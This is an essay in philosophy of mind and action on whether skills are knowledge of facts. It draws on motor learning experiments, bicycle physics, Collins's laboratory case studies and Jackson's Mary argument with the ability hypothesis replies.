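Stanley and Krakauer regard what happens in mirror tracing as a kind of adaptation, an automatic correction that can occur even against a person's intentions. Psychologists study adaptation by asking people to reach for a target on a screen while seeing only a cursor that represents their hand, not the hand itself. The experimenters then make the cursor move at an angle to the hand, often 45 degrees.

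Suppose that a cursor moves 45 degrees anticlockwise of your hand. You can hit a target at twelve o'clock by aiming at half past one. In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer told people to do something like this. According to the summary in *What drives slow wave activity during early non-REM sleep*, a paper on sleep and learning, the participants cancelled the rotation completely at first but then made larger and larger errors. Their hands drifted past half past one, which carried the cursor clockwise of the target. The likely reason is that an unconscious process treats the gap between the person's aim and the cursor's path as a mistake, although the person intended it.

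Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, found the same drift but trained their participants for longer. The participants eventually changed their strategy to make up for the errors.

Three years later Jordan Taylor, Krakauer and Richard Ivry measured the two processes separately. Before each movement, people said which of the numbered marks around the target they were aiming at. The researchers subtracted this aim from the direction the hand went to get the unconscious part, so if a person aimed 30 degrees to one side and the hand went 45 degrees to the same side, the unconscious part was 15 degrees. The aims changed a lot at the start, as people tried out solutions, and then settled down, while the unconscious part grew slowly and steadily.

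According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, people change their aim more when the rotation is larger, but the unconscious adjustment stays about the same for rotations from 15 to 90 degrees. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues from data on rotations of 20, 40 and 60 degrees that the two are not independent, because the more people correct by aiming, the less error remains to drive the unconscious adjustment.

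People in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment could use a fact as soon as they heard it, without practice. So even a movement as simple as reaching for a dot can depend on knowledge that people can put into a sentence. This counts against premise 2 and against the view that facts only help beginners talk about a skill.

Still, the unconscious part isn't knowledge of a fact in any ordinary sense. It can pull people's hands away from where they know they should aim. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* explains that it also leaves an aftereffect, so people asked to forget any strategy and reach straight for the target may reach 20 degrees to one side while believing they are reaching straight. Nobody would call that error know-how. If know-how is something people can use on purpose, this adjustment helps to explain know-how but is not an example of it.

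Mirror tracing doesn't fit this pattern, though. If you see your pencil too far to the right, you would normally move it left, but in a mirror that reverses left and right, this takes the pencil even further to the right. Automatic correction should therefore make mirror tracing worse. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* gives evidence that it does so even after a few days of practice, which raises the question of how H.M. learned the task. In an experiment on this question, the unconscious process slowly became better suited to the mirror as people practised, though people differed a great deal.

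H.M. therefore probably didn't learn to trace the star by ordinary adaptation or by remembering a strategy. The usual scores for the task don't show what he did learn. According to *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* (2026), the scores are the total time and the number of times the pencil crosses a border, and beginners struggle because their well-practised responses conflict with what they see. A better score could mean that a person moves more steadily or no longer starts in the wrong direction. The second improvement looks more like learning what to do, the part of skill Stanley and Krakauer wanted to reserve for knowledge of facts.

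Researchers in this field no longer divide learning neatly into a conscious part for facts and an unconscious part for skill. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (2024) distinguishes reasoning about what to do, gradually refining the movement, and retrieving what worked before. Someone learning to serve at tennis would need all three. This makes premise 2 implausible for most skills, but it doesn't support the view that a skill is *only* knowledge of facts.

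### Catching and choking

Athletes can be wrong about what they do. As a ball flies towards a player, her eyes jump ahead one or more times to where it is about to be, yet players believe they watch the ball the whole time. Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson argue from this that people can know how to catch without having correct beliefs about how they do it, and that know-how therefore differs from knowledge of facts.

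Pavese replies that a false belief doesn't rule out a true one. A player who says that she never takes her eyes off the ball may also believe, in some sense, that her way of following it is likely to work. Pavese relies on Stalnaker's account of belief as a disposition to act. But if every regular movement of a successful person counts as a belief, it is unsurprising that skilled people have beliefs about what they do.

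A better reply is that a player can know that *this* is a way to catch a ball, where "this" refers to whatever she does, including the jumps of her eyes. She can know it despite her false belief about her eyes, just as you can know that this car will get you to work while being quite wrong about how its engine works. However, she learns very little about how to catch from that fact, and what her eyes and hands do explains most of her success.

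Dreyfus, who denied that experts act on knowledge of facts, compared rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which the rider has to remove to become skilled. Experiments seem to support him. In 2002 Sian Beilock and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while attending to their own swing or while doing a second task that distracted them. The golfers putted more accurately when distracted. Experienced footballers also dribbled better when distracted, but only with their stronger foot. With their weaker foot, they did better when they attended to what they were doing, as novices did with either foot.

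This fits Polanyi's claim that attending to the parts of a skill disrupts it, but only for skills people have already mastered. It might also explain choking, when a good player does much worse than usual under pressure, because the pressure may make her attend to movements she normally leaves alone. The rival explanation is that worry distracts her from the game. The golf results suggest that distraction alone needn't hurt an expert's putting, but listening for a sound is a mild distraction compared with the thought of losing a championship. These experiments also had no crowd and no prize, so they show what attention does to performance more clearly than what causes choking.

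Even if attention causes choking, it doesn't follow that experts lack knowledge of facts. Like Ginet with his doorknob, a golfer may act on what she knows without thinking about it, and she may putt worse if she does think about it. Stanley and Krakauer say that expert athletes pay no less attention than novices and notice more of their own errors. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, argues that elite athletes continue to use knowledge of facts to get better. A player who wants to change her serve has to attend to it, and may play worse for a while. Her situation seems similar to that of the footballers using their weaker foot, so Dreyfus could be right about how experts perform at their best but wrong about how they reached that level.

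### Dogs, babies and ants

A baby can't state any facts, but seems to know how to do some things. Alva Noë, Jennifer Hornsby and Dreyfus have all used babies or animals against intellectualism, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some animals and babies know how to do things.
2. To know a fact, one must have the concepts it involves, and these animals and babies don't have them.
3. So know-how is not knowledge of facts.

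Stanley and Williamson rejected premise 2. We say that a dog knows that its owner is arriving, or that a baby knows that its mother is in the room, as readily as we say that a dog knows how to fetch a stick. This usage is weak evidence, because people also say that a thermostat knows when the room is cold. A better reason to reject the premise is that psychologists who study animals routinely attribute concepts to many of them, based on experiments. If dogs have concepts, a dog may know the relevant fact even though it can't state it.

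Insects are a harder case. Michael Devitt mentions the desert ant, which wanders until it finds food and then heads straight back to its nest. We say that the ant knows where its nest is, but Devitt thinks it would be soft-minded to credit the ant with any attitude to a proposition. Felix and Stephens report that Stanley replies much as he does about the fielder who knows when to raise his glove, by arguing that the same reasoning would show that knowing *where* isn't knowledge of facts either. Devitt is willing to accept that. He can say that you know a fact when you know where the station is, but that the ant knows where its nest is without knowing a fact.

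Intellectualists can also reject premise 1 for ants. John McDowell pointed out that an animal's behaviour may have a goal, as ours does, but differ in other ways that matter, such as not being open to revision for a reason. Ryle, who opposed intellectualism, similarly observed that saying a man can swim implies that he learned to, whereas a puppy may swim without lessons. If swimming is merely something a puppy can do, it is not a counterexample to intellectualism, just as the sunflower's turning towards the light is not.

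Stanley and Krakauer leave open whether animals have skills at all. An experiment from Squire's laboratory shows why similar behaviour in people and animals may not settle the question. The task was to learn which object in each of eight pairs was "correct". Healthy people memorise the correct objects in two or three sessions. Monkeys take about 500 trials, and they still learn after damage to the part of the brain that H.M. lost. They fail only if the damage reaches other areas, including one that is important for habits. So people and monkeys can both learn to choose the correct objects while using different memory systems.

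The researchers then gave the same task to E.P. and another patient with severe amnesia. They learned it too, but needed 36 and 28 sessions. By the end they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time. Before each session they couldn't describe the task or the objects, and during it they never recognised that they had done the task before.

It is hard to say whether E.P. knew which objects were correct. If he did, people can have what looks like knowledge of a fact without declarative memory, and premise 3 of the memory argument is false. If he didn't, then consistently choosing correctly isn't enough for knowing a fact. An intellectualist can say that he didn't know, and that monkeys choose by habit while healthy people choose by knowledge. But E.P. was a person who learned as monkeys do, so intellectualists can't assume that what people learn by long repetition must be knowledge of facts just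 because the learners are people.

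## Can a skill be put into words?

E.P. couldn't describe the task he had mastered, and Anna can say little more about how she stays upright on her bicycle. Other people have tried to put her skill into words.

### Steering into the fall

A bicycle balances while its weight and the rider's are above the line between the two points where the wheels touch the ground. If Anna starts to fall to the left, she steers to the left, and the wheels move back underneath her, much as you keep a broomstick upright on your palm by moving your hand under it. *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011) credits William Rankine with giving this explanation in 1869. It follows that to turn right, a cyclist first has to steer slightly left, so that she begins to fall to the right, and then steer right to catch herself. Many people do this every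 day without knowing it.

Polanyi gave a more exact rule in *Personal Knowledge*. For any given lean, the sharpness of the curve that stops the rider from falling further is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. As a formula:

r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here r is the radius of the curve in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, θ is the angle of lean, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81. If Anna leans at 5°, g tan θ is about 0.858. At 5 metres per second she needs a curve with a radius of 25 ÷ 0.858, or about 29 metres. At twice that speed she needs 100 ÷ 0.858, or about 117 metres, which is four times the radius. At 1 metre per second, a slow walk, the radius is only about 1.2 metres, which is why it is so hard to stay up on a slow bicycle.

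The lean stays the same on a curve of exactly this radius. Wertheim (2007) points out in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding* that the rider has to steer a little more tightly to come upright again.

Polanyi thought this rule was useless to a cyclist, because nobody can estimate her speed and lean and do the calculation before she falls. He added that a rider who could do so would fall off anyway, because the rule leaves out factors that matter in practice. A beginner could perhaps use the simpler advice to steer towards the side she is falling to, but it doesn't specify how far or how soon to steer.

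The rule leaves out the fact that a bicycle does some of the steering itself. In *The stability of the bicycle*, Jones (2006, first published in 1970) observed that a riderless bicycle stays up for about 20 seconds after a push, while a stationary one falls in about two. One popular explanation was that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, which turns it towards the lean. The other was that the front wheel touches the ground slightly behind the line of the steering axis, so it trails like a shopping trolley's castor and the ground pushes it into the lean.

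Jones tried to build a bicycle that nobody could ride. On his first machine, he cancelled the gyroscopic effect with a second front wheel that spun backwards clear of the ground. It collapsed almost at once without a rider, but Jones could ride it easily, and just about manage with no hands. On another, he moved the front wheel four inches forward, which removed the helpful trailing effect and made the bicycle "very dodgy" to ride, but he managed. A machine with reversed front forks was remarkably good at righting itself but awkward to ride, and Jones concluded that it was too stable to steer.

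In 2011 Kooijman and colleagues built a bicycle without the gyroscopic and trail effects often used to explain why bicycles stay upright. It had small wheels, extra wheels to cancel their spin, and a front wheel that touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. Above about 2.3 metres per second it still stayed up without a rider, and it recovered when somebody hit it from the side. Its front part carried its weight low and well forward, so it tended to fall faster than the rest, as a pencil falls faster than a broomstick, and this turned the wheel into the fall. They found no simple feature that guarantees that a bicycle will be stable, and said that exactly how people balance one remains an open question.

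So people rode bicycles for more than a century while the experts' explanations were incomplete or partly wrong. This supports Polanyi's point that people can know how to cycle before anybody has worked out how they do it. It doesn't show that the skill can't be described. The equations for the riderless bicycle predicted its wobbles fairly well. A full account of Anna's riding would also have to include her nerves and muscles, which is harder but not obviously impossible.

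### The bicycle that steers backwards

Sometimes the fact a skill depends on is easy to remember, but knowing it isn't enough to perform the skill. Welders gave the video maker Destin Sandlin a bicycle with a gear that turns the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. Sandlin knew that to steer left he had to turn the handlebars right, but he couldn't ride it, and neither could anyone else who tried. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, he needed eight months of daily practice, while his young son needed two weeks. Once Sandlin had learned, he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, although he recovered that skill in 15 minutes.

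This is an anecdote about one man, so it doesn't tell us how long most people would take. But it is a harder case for intellectualists than the learner at the pool, who had only the vague instruction "Swim like that". Sandlin's instruction was precise, and he could surely have turned the handlebars either way on request while standing still. On Pavese's model, a person grasps a way of acting practically when she represents it through operations that she can carry out and combine. Sandlin still fell off, even though he could carry out every operation.

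Pavese could answer that he couldn't yet combine them at the speed balancing requires, with an old habit working against him. That seems right, but it means he spent the eight months on something other than finding out what to do.

By contrast, the people in Mazzoni and Krakauer's cursor experiment could use a fact as soon as they were told it. Someone reaching for a dot can work out where to aim before she moves, whereas a cyclist has to keep correcting. Whether a fact can guide an action seems to depend partly on how much time the action allows for applying it.

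### Copying a laser

Scientists have more time than cyclists, and they write down what they do. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how physicists learned to build a new laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser used carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to arc through a gas instead of spreading evenly as the laser requires. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

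In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built such a laser or were trying to. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Even after a visit, their first attempt often failed, and they had to go back or ring up again. Their informants had always built a working laser themselves. Twice, people told Collins that they had failed to learn from somebody who had all the particulars but had never built one.

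The details of building one laser suggest that the skill could be put into words. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalled that people who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't show the lengths of the wires, but someone could have written down that this wire must be short.

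Written information could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to make electrodes that way could not do it. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. But the British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist admitted to always telling the truth, "but not the whole truth".

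Collins drew a much stronger conclusion, that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. His argument, which has little to do with lasers, is that no list of the ways people use the symbol *x* in algebra could tell anyone how to use it in future. This is similar to Wittgenstein's point about the pupil who adds 2. The laser study supports a more modest claim, that scientists know useful things they leave out of their articles, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they haven't noticed them.

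### Thread, grease and patience

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case in which nobody seems to have been hiding much. Physicists hoping to detect gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck. They measure this with a number called Q, which is higher the longer the material rings. Until the summer of 1999, nobody in the West had achieved a Q of more than about 50 million with sapphire, although a team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million some 20 years earlier. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

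The experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing, and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If energy leaks out through the thread, the reading is too low.

In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks but only reached a Q of about 20 million. When they asked him about it, he said the crystal was not as good as he had told them. The Glasgow physicists had watched him work and still trusted him. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after a week of long days they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian help.

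They had learned several things from watching Checkhov. He spent half as long pumping out the air, because only the final measurement needs the best vacuum. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, and he used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire. He also greased the thread with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin turned out to be too dry for this, and the Glasgow notebook recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

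Most of this is easy to say, and Collins says it in his article. The Russians' own book had already mentioned pork fat. The right amount of grease is harder to describe. One of the Glasgow physicists judged it by looking at the band the thread left on the crystal, and could only say that there was "a feel for what's enough". The group also said that Checkhov had taught them patience, since he would make tiny adjustments for days before accepting a low reading.

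Words can still help people persist while they learn a skill. Collins recommends that scientists report how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it takes them now. If you believed that people learn to cycle in one minute, you would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that it couldn't be done. Someone who told you that it takes much longer wouldn't be describing any part of the skill, but you might then keep trying until you learned it.

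Personal contact wasn't strictly necessary either. Collins mentions an Australian group that reported reproducing the Russian results independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

### Three reasons for silence

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge by the reason why people don't put it into words:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. The short wire in the laser is an example.
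- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins's main example is balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes this kind of knowledge, because the cyclist has to understand what other people expect of her.

Collins disagreed with Polanyi about the bicycle, arguing that we could use Polanyi's rule as a set of instructions if our brains worked much faster or if we cycled on a small asteroid with very weak gravity. The asteroid case is plausible because the time something takes to topple is inversely proportional to the square root of the strength of gravity. If a stationary bicycle falls over in two seconds on Earth, it would take 200 seconds where gravity is 10,000 times weaker. That is long enough to measure your lean, look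 up the right curve in a table, and turn the handlebars. So the rule is useless to us only because we are too slow, and engineers can build machines that balance a bicycle by calculation.

Collins's argument is a good objection to the view that the rules of balancing can't be stated even in principle. It doesn't show that Anna already knows the rule, or that the cyclist on the asteroid knows what Anna knows. He would be applying theory before each movement, as in what Ryle called the intellectualist legend, and on Earth he would fall off. Ryle never claimed that a skill couldn't be described, so the argument doesn't count against his view.

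Collective knowledge is harder to put into words. You could write down when drivers in one city give way to cyclists, but the habits change, and a reader would still have to judge whether *this* driver has seen her. Taber (2013) reports in a review of the book that, for Collins, individuals are parasites that feed on the knowledge of their society, and that machines can't act as people do when an action depends on its social context. Computer programs now hold fluent conversations, which makes the claim about machines hard to maintain for language. But those programs learned conversation from enormous amounts of human writing rather than being given its rules, much as Collins would expect a newcomer to learn from being among speakers.

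According to Taber, Collins also classifies the craft knowledge that laboratories find hard to pass on as collective. Some of it may be, but the pumping time and the length of the thread look relational. In the 2001 article, Collins thought that no knowledge of the deepest kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already spoke the same "language of science".

### Telling somebody how

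Ryle wrote that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, develops this contrast into an argument against intellectualism, which goes roughly like this:

1. People can easily pass on their knowledge of a fact by telling somebody.
2. People can't easily pass on know-how by telling somebody.
3. So know-how is not knowledge of a fact.

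Poston adds that people can pass on knowing *where* or *when* as easily as knowing *that*. This is awkward for intellectualists, because their argument from grammar relies on the similarity between "knows how" and "knows where".

In *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, Peet rejects the second premise as a general claim, because people sometimes acquire know-how just by accepting what somebody tells them. If my front door sticks and I tell you to lift the handle while you push, you then know how to open it. You needed no practice, because you could already lift and push. Poston could reply that swimming is different, and that intellectualism is false if even one kind of know-how isn't knowledge of a fact.

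The first premise isn't true of every fact either. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019) argues that facts and know-how are both sometimes easy and sometimes hard to pass on. If a mathematician tells a small child that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the child learns little, because she doesn't know what a prime number is. Cath has also defended intellectualism against Poston's kind of argument in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, according to the summary on PhilArchive. An intellectualist can say something similar about the learner at the pool, who hears a true sentence but can't yet grasp the fact the way a swimmer does.

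But the child doesn't understand the sentence, whereas Sandlin understood every word of his instruction and still couldn't ride. So intellectualists need facts that a person can fail to learn, in the relevant way, from a sentence he understands and believes. Perry's shopper seems to have missed such a fact when he didn't realise that he himself was making the mess.

Stanley has tried to explain know-how as knowledge about oneself of this sort, but Poston argues that the two differ in crucial ways. One clear difference is that you can correct the shopper by saying "It's you", but you can't teach the learner to swim by choosing the right pronoun.

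Stanley also answers that skilled people *can* state what they know. While she is riding, Anna can say "This is how I do it", and her sentence is true. It relies on the word "this" to pick out her way of riding, but it still states a fact, much as I tell you a fact when I point and say "The station is over there".

When I point to the station, you know where it is, but when Anna shows you how she rides, you know only that she rides like that, and you are no better off than the learner at the pool. You may not even know which parts of the performance matter. Checkhov could truthfully have said "This is how I do it" while he ran a thread behind his ear, but the Glasgow physicists would still have had to find out whose ears would work.

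Being able to say the sentence doesn't guarantee the skill either. Glick's swimmer who has lost her memory can watch the recording of herself and truthfully say "That is how I swim", but she would still drown. An intellectualist will answer that she and Anna think of their own movements in different ways, and that only Anna's way is practical. That may be so, but both could use the same words, so the words don't capture the difference.

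## Mary and the colour red: a new fact or a new ability?

Nobody learns to swim from a description alone, which is hardly surprising, since swimming takes practice. A person who has never seen colours also can't learn from a description what red looks like. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson thought this was much more serious, because it showed that physical science leaves out some facts.

### Everything physical there is to know

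Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, began with an imaginary man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everybody else. If somebody blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them the same way again. He says he sees two colours, as different as yellow and blue. Scientists might find out how Fred's eyes and brain separate these colours without knowing what his extra colour is like. If surgeons could then give everyone eyes like Fred's, people would say they were finally going to find out what it is like.

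In this thought experiment, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room. From black and white books and television lectures, she learns every physical fact about colour and about the people who see it. She knows which wavelengths reach us from the sky, what they do to the retina, and how the brain then makes somebody say "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, and it seems obvious that she learns something.

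Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Even so, there is something about other people that she doesn't yet know, because she discovers it when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that are not part of the physical story.

"Physical" here covers completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and whatever follows from them about causes and effects. Jackson's target was physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. If he was right, his argument also casts doubt on the claim that all factual truths come from science. A defender of that claim could reply that Mary found out about red by looking at a tomato, and that looking is observation. But she couldn't pass on what she observed to a reader in another black and white room.

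Step 2 is about *other* people because, before Mary saw red, there were no facts about her own experience of red for her lessons to leave out. Physicalists can agree that she learns about her own experience once she has it. Their problem is that other people's experiences of tomatoes were like the one she now has all along, and Mary didn't know this although she knew everything physical about them. Nor had she just failed to draw a conclusion, since on seeing the tomato she would hardly say that she could have worked it out in her room by reasoning further.

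### Vegemite and chopsticks

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities and not facts. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. If you have never tasted it, no lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach you what it is like. Lewis held that you gain information when you rule out a possibility, as when you see rain through the window and rule out a dry day. In his view, tasting Vegemite rules out nothing, but afterwards you can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

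David Lewis compared people to a machine with two parts. One part stores facts and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to, for recognising that pattern later. If you give the machine a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it has all the information but no template. When it is exposed to the pattern, it makes a template and can then recognise the pattern, but it gains no information.

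Lewis and Nemirow use Ryle's distinction to let physicalists agree with Jackson that Mary learns something when she sees red. On their account, she gains abilities. Her lessons could have included every fact and still left her something to learn, just as Ben still has to learn to ride after he has mastered the mechanics of bicycles. Lessons can't give anyone these abilities, Lewis wrote, and "who would have thought that they could?" Nemirow compared what Mary gains to being able to wiggle one's ears, Lewis to being able to use chopsticks, and D. H. Mellor to knowing how to ride a bicycle. On this view, what Mary learns is no more evidence of non-physical properties than what Ben learns.

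The reply needs three claims, which *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* separates:

- Knowing what red is like consists of abilities.
- These abilities resemble the ability to ride a bicycle or use chopsticks.
- People acquire abilities of that kind without learning any new fact.

Lewis admitted that some abilities require only information. For example, you only need the combination to know how to open a combination lock. So he had to show that Mary's abilities require more than information.

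Jackson agreed that Mary gains abilities but doubted that she gains nothing else. Suppose that in her room she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds, the view that we can't know what other people experience. When she sees the tomato, she thinks that she now knows what tomatoes look like to other people. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising from her own case alone, but finally decides that she does know. Her abilities stayed the same throughout, so she can't have been wondering about those. Jackson concluded that she was wondering whether she had learned a fact about other people, though he admitted that this was not a proof.

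Mary's doubt does seem to be about a fact, but she may have already known that fact. She learned in her room that tomatoes affect most people's brains in much the same way, and she can now check that they affect hers that way too. If having an experience is just being in a certain brain state, this settles her question. The only change is that she can now think of that state as one she has been in herself.

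### Can the knowledge and the abilities come apart?

When you look at one of two hundred reds on a paint chart, you know what that shade is like, but an hour later you can't imagine it exactly or tell it from its neighbours. So you seem to have had the knowledge without the abilities. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, Michael Tye thinks that you know a fact during the experience, which you could express as "*This* is what it's like", and that afterwards you have only abilities. If Tye is right, Mary knows a fact of this kind while she looks at the tomato, and a physicalist needs some other answer to Jackson.

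Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, argues that someone could also have the abilities without the knowledge. He appeals to William Molyneux, who asked John Locke in the seventeenth century whether a man born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would know which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. If he would, he seems to have been able to recognise the look of a cube before he knew what seeing one was like. Zakeri and Ghasemi, in *The Ability Hypothesis*, defend Lewis and Nemirow against this objection. One weakness of the objection is that recognising is only one of Lewis's three abilities. Another is that a cube has corners that you can feel as well as see, whereas redness has no such feature to help Mary.

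Arguments over such cases tend to end in stalemate, because each side can deny the other's description of them. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* therefore contains a different objection, that skills themselves depend on knowing what things feel like. When Anna learned to ride, she learned how it feels to be upright and how it feels to start falling, and to correct her steering when she felt herself start to fall. With chopsticks, you learn how they feel when you hold them properly, so you can look at the food instead of your fingers. If skills do depend on this, the comparison with cycling can't show that Mary learns no fact, because learning to cycle also includes learning what something is like, and we would first have to decide whether that is a fact.

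This is a believable account of cycling, but it isn't true of everything people learn to do. The people in Polanyi's noise experiment learned to control a twitch they couldn't feel. The objection fits Mary's abilities better, since she has to experience red before she can remember it. But Lewis can say that the experience merely *causes* the abilities, and that having an experience is not the same as learning a truth about it. The objection leaves the question open. That is a bigger problem for Jackson than for Lewis, because Jackson needs step 2 to be true, while Lewis only needs another plausible explanation of why Mary seems to learn something.

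### If knowing how is knowing a fact

Stanley and Williamson thought that intellectualism refuted the ability reply. On their analysis, if Mary knows how to imagine red, then she knows of some way that it is a way for her to imagine red. This is knowledge of a fact, so she seems to learn a fact when she learns how to imagine red.

In *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, Stoljar turns this into a dilemma. If Mary didn't know this fact in her room, her lessons left out a fact. If she did, it seems she already knew how to imagine red, so Lewis can't explain what she learns by saying that she learns how to do something. She might still gain an ability, as the pianist would if she got her arms back, but we wouldn't say the pianist had learned anything.

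Cath argued in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism* (2008), and in the journal article *The Ability Hypothesis and the New Knowledge-how* (2009), that Mary could learn how to imagine red without learning a new fact. Intellectualists already believe that the learner at the pool knows the relevant fact about swimming but doesn't know how to swim, because she doesn't grasp that fact in the practical way. Mary could be in the same position. In her room she had a complete physiological description of a way of imagining red, and knew that it was a way for her to do it. Once she has seen red, she grasps this same fact under a practical mode of presentation, and so knows how to imagine red.

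This works because "Mary gains no new knowledge of facts" can mean two things. It can mean that she knows no proposition that she didn't know before, or that nothing about her knowledge of propositions has changed. Lewis and Nemirow meant the second, because they thought her new abilities had nothing to do with knowing propositions. But physicalism requires only the first. Cath doesn't believe that intellectualism is true, as the story of the lucky light bulb showed, but argues that the ability reply can survive even if it is.

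The rebuilt reply inherits the problems of practical modes of presentation. It also depends on there being a *way* of imagining red. But once you have seen red, you seem to imagine it just by imagining it, much as you clench a fist, and intellectualism was least convincing about such simple actions. Since Mary knew the fact all along, the fact also can't explain what changed when she saw the tomato. Only her new practical way of grasping it could explain that, and this sounds very like the ability Lewis started with. Lewis remarked that a machine with a description but no template "lacks information in usable form".

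### An old fact in a new way

Cath's version turns the ability reply into a form of the reply that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Most philosophers who give the old-fact reply don't mention know-how. They compare Mary to Lois Lane, who knows that Superman is afraid of kryptonite but not that Clark Kent is. Since Superman is Clark Kent, they say, there is only one fact here, and Lois comes to know it under another name when she learns that Clark Kent is afraid of kryptonite.

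David Chalmers objects that people who learn an old fact in a new way always learn a new fact as well. Lois, for instance, learns that one man both works as a reporter and flies. Cath answers with a story of Lewis's about two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If they found out, they would know more, but according to Lewis they wouldn't know any more propositions.

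So Chalmers accepts at least one kind of exception to his principle. Cath suggests that practical knowledge may be another, since Stanley and Williamson modelled practical modes of presentation on the way people think of themselves. This is possible, but the resemblance was already weak. Presumably you could tell one of the gods which god he is, but nobody in Mary's room could have told her what red was like.

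Stoljar thinks Cath's solution may suit some physicalists but would not have suited Lewis, who listed six ways of missing the point of the Mary story, four of them related to this idea. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks most readers are wrong to suppose Lewis denied Mary any kind of knowing that. Lewis used "information" in a special sense. If it covers only what rules out possibilities, he could consistently allow her some new knowledge of a fact, as long as that knowledge ruled out nothing, though this does not settle whether he would have wanted to.

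Stoljar proposes a different way to explain how Mary gains knowledge. "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can mean that she knows the answer to a question, but it can also mean that she knows a certain type of experience. Similarly, "Mary loves what it is like to see red" means that she loves the experience, not an answer. If Mary gets to know the experience, she gains knowledge, even if she already knew every fact and how to imagine red.

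### Acquaintance and Jackson's change of mind

Russell used the term "acquaintance" for knowing an experience, as opposed to knowing a truth about it. Paul Churchland used this idea against Jackson, suggesting that Mary's lessons gave her knowledge by description, while seeing the tomato gave her knowledge by acquaintance. On this view, she may get to know in a new way something that her lessons had already described. Jackson replied that what matters is whether she knew everything before she left the room, regardless of the kind of knowledge.

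This reply assumes that "everything" means every truth. If acquaintance is not knowledge of truths, Mary could have known every truth and still not have been acquainted with red. But not everyone who appeals to acquaintance is defending physicalism. In *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism*, Gertler (2019) reports that most dualists, who think that the mind is not wholly physical, accept that Mary gains new knowledge that requires direct acquaintance, and that some physicalists do too. So acquaintance can explain why Mary had to wait until she saw the tomato, but it doesn't settle whether she learned a new truth. Neither the dualist nor the physicalist use of acquaintance depends on whether Anna's skill is knowledge of a fact.

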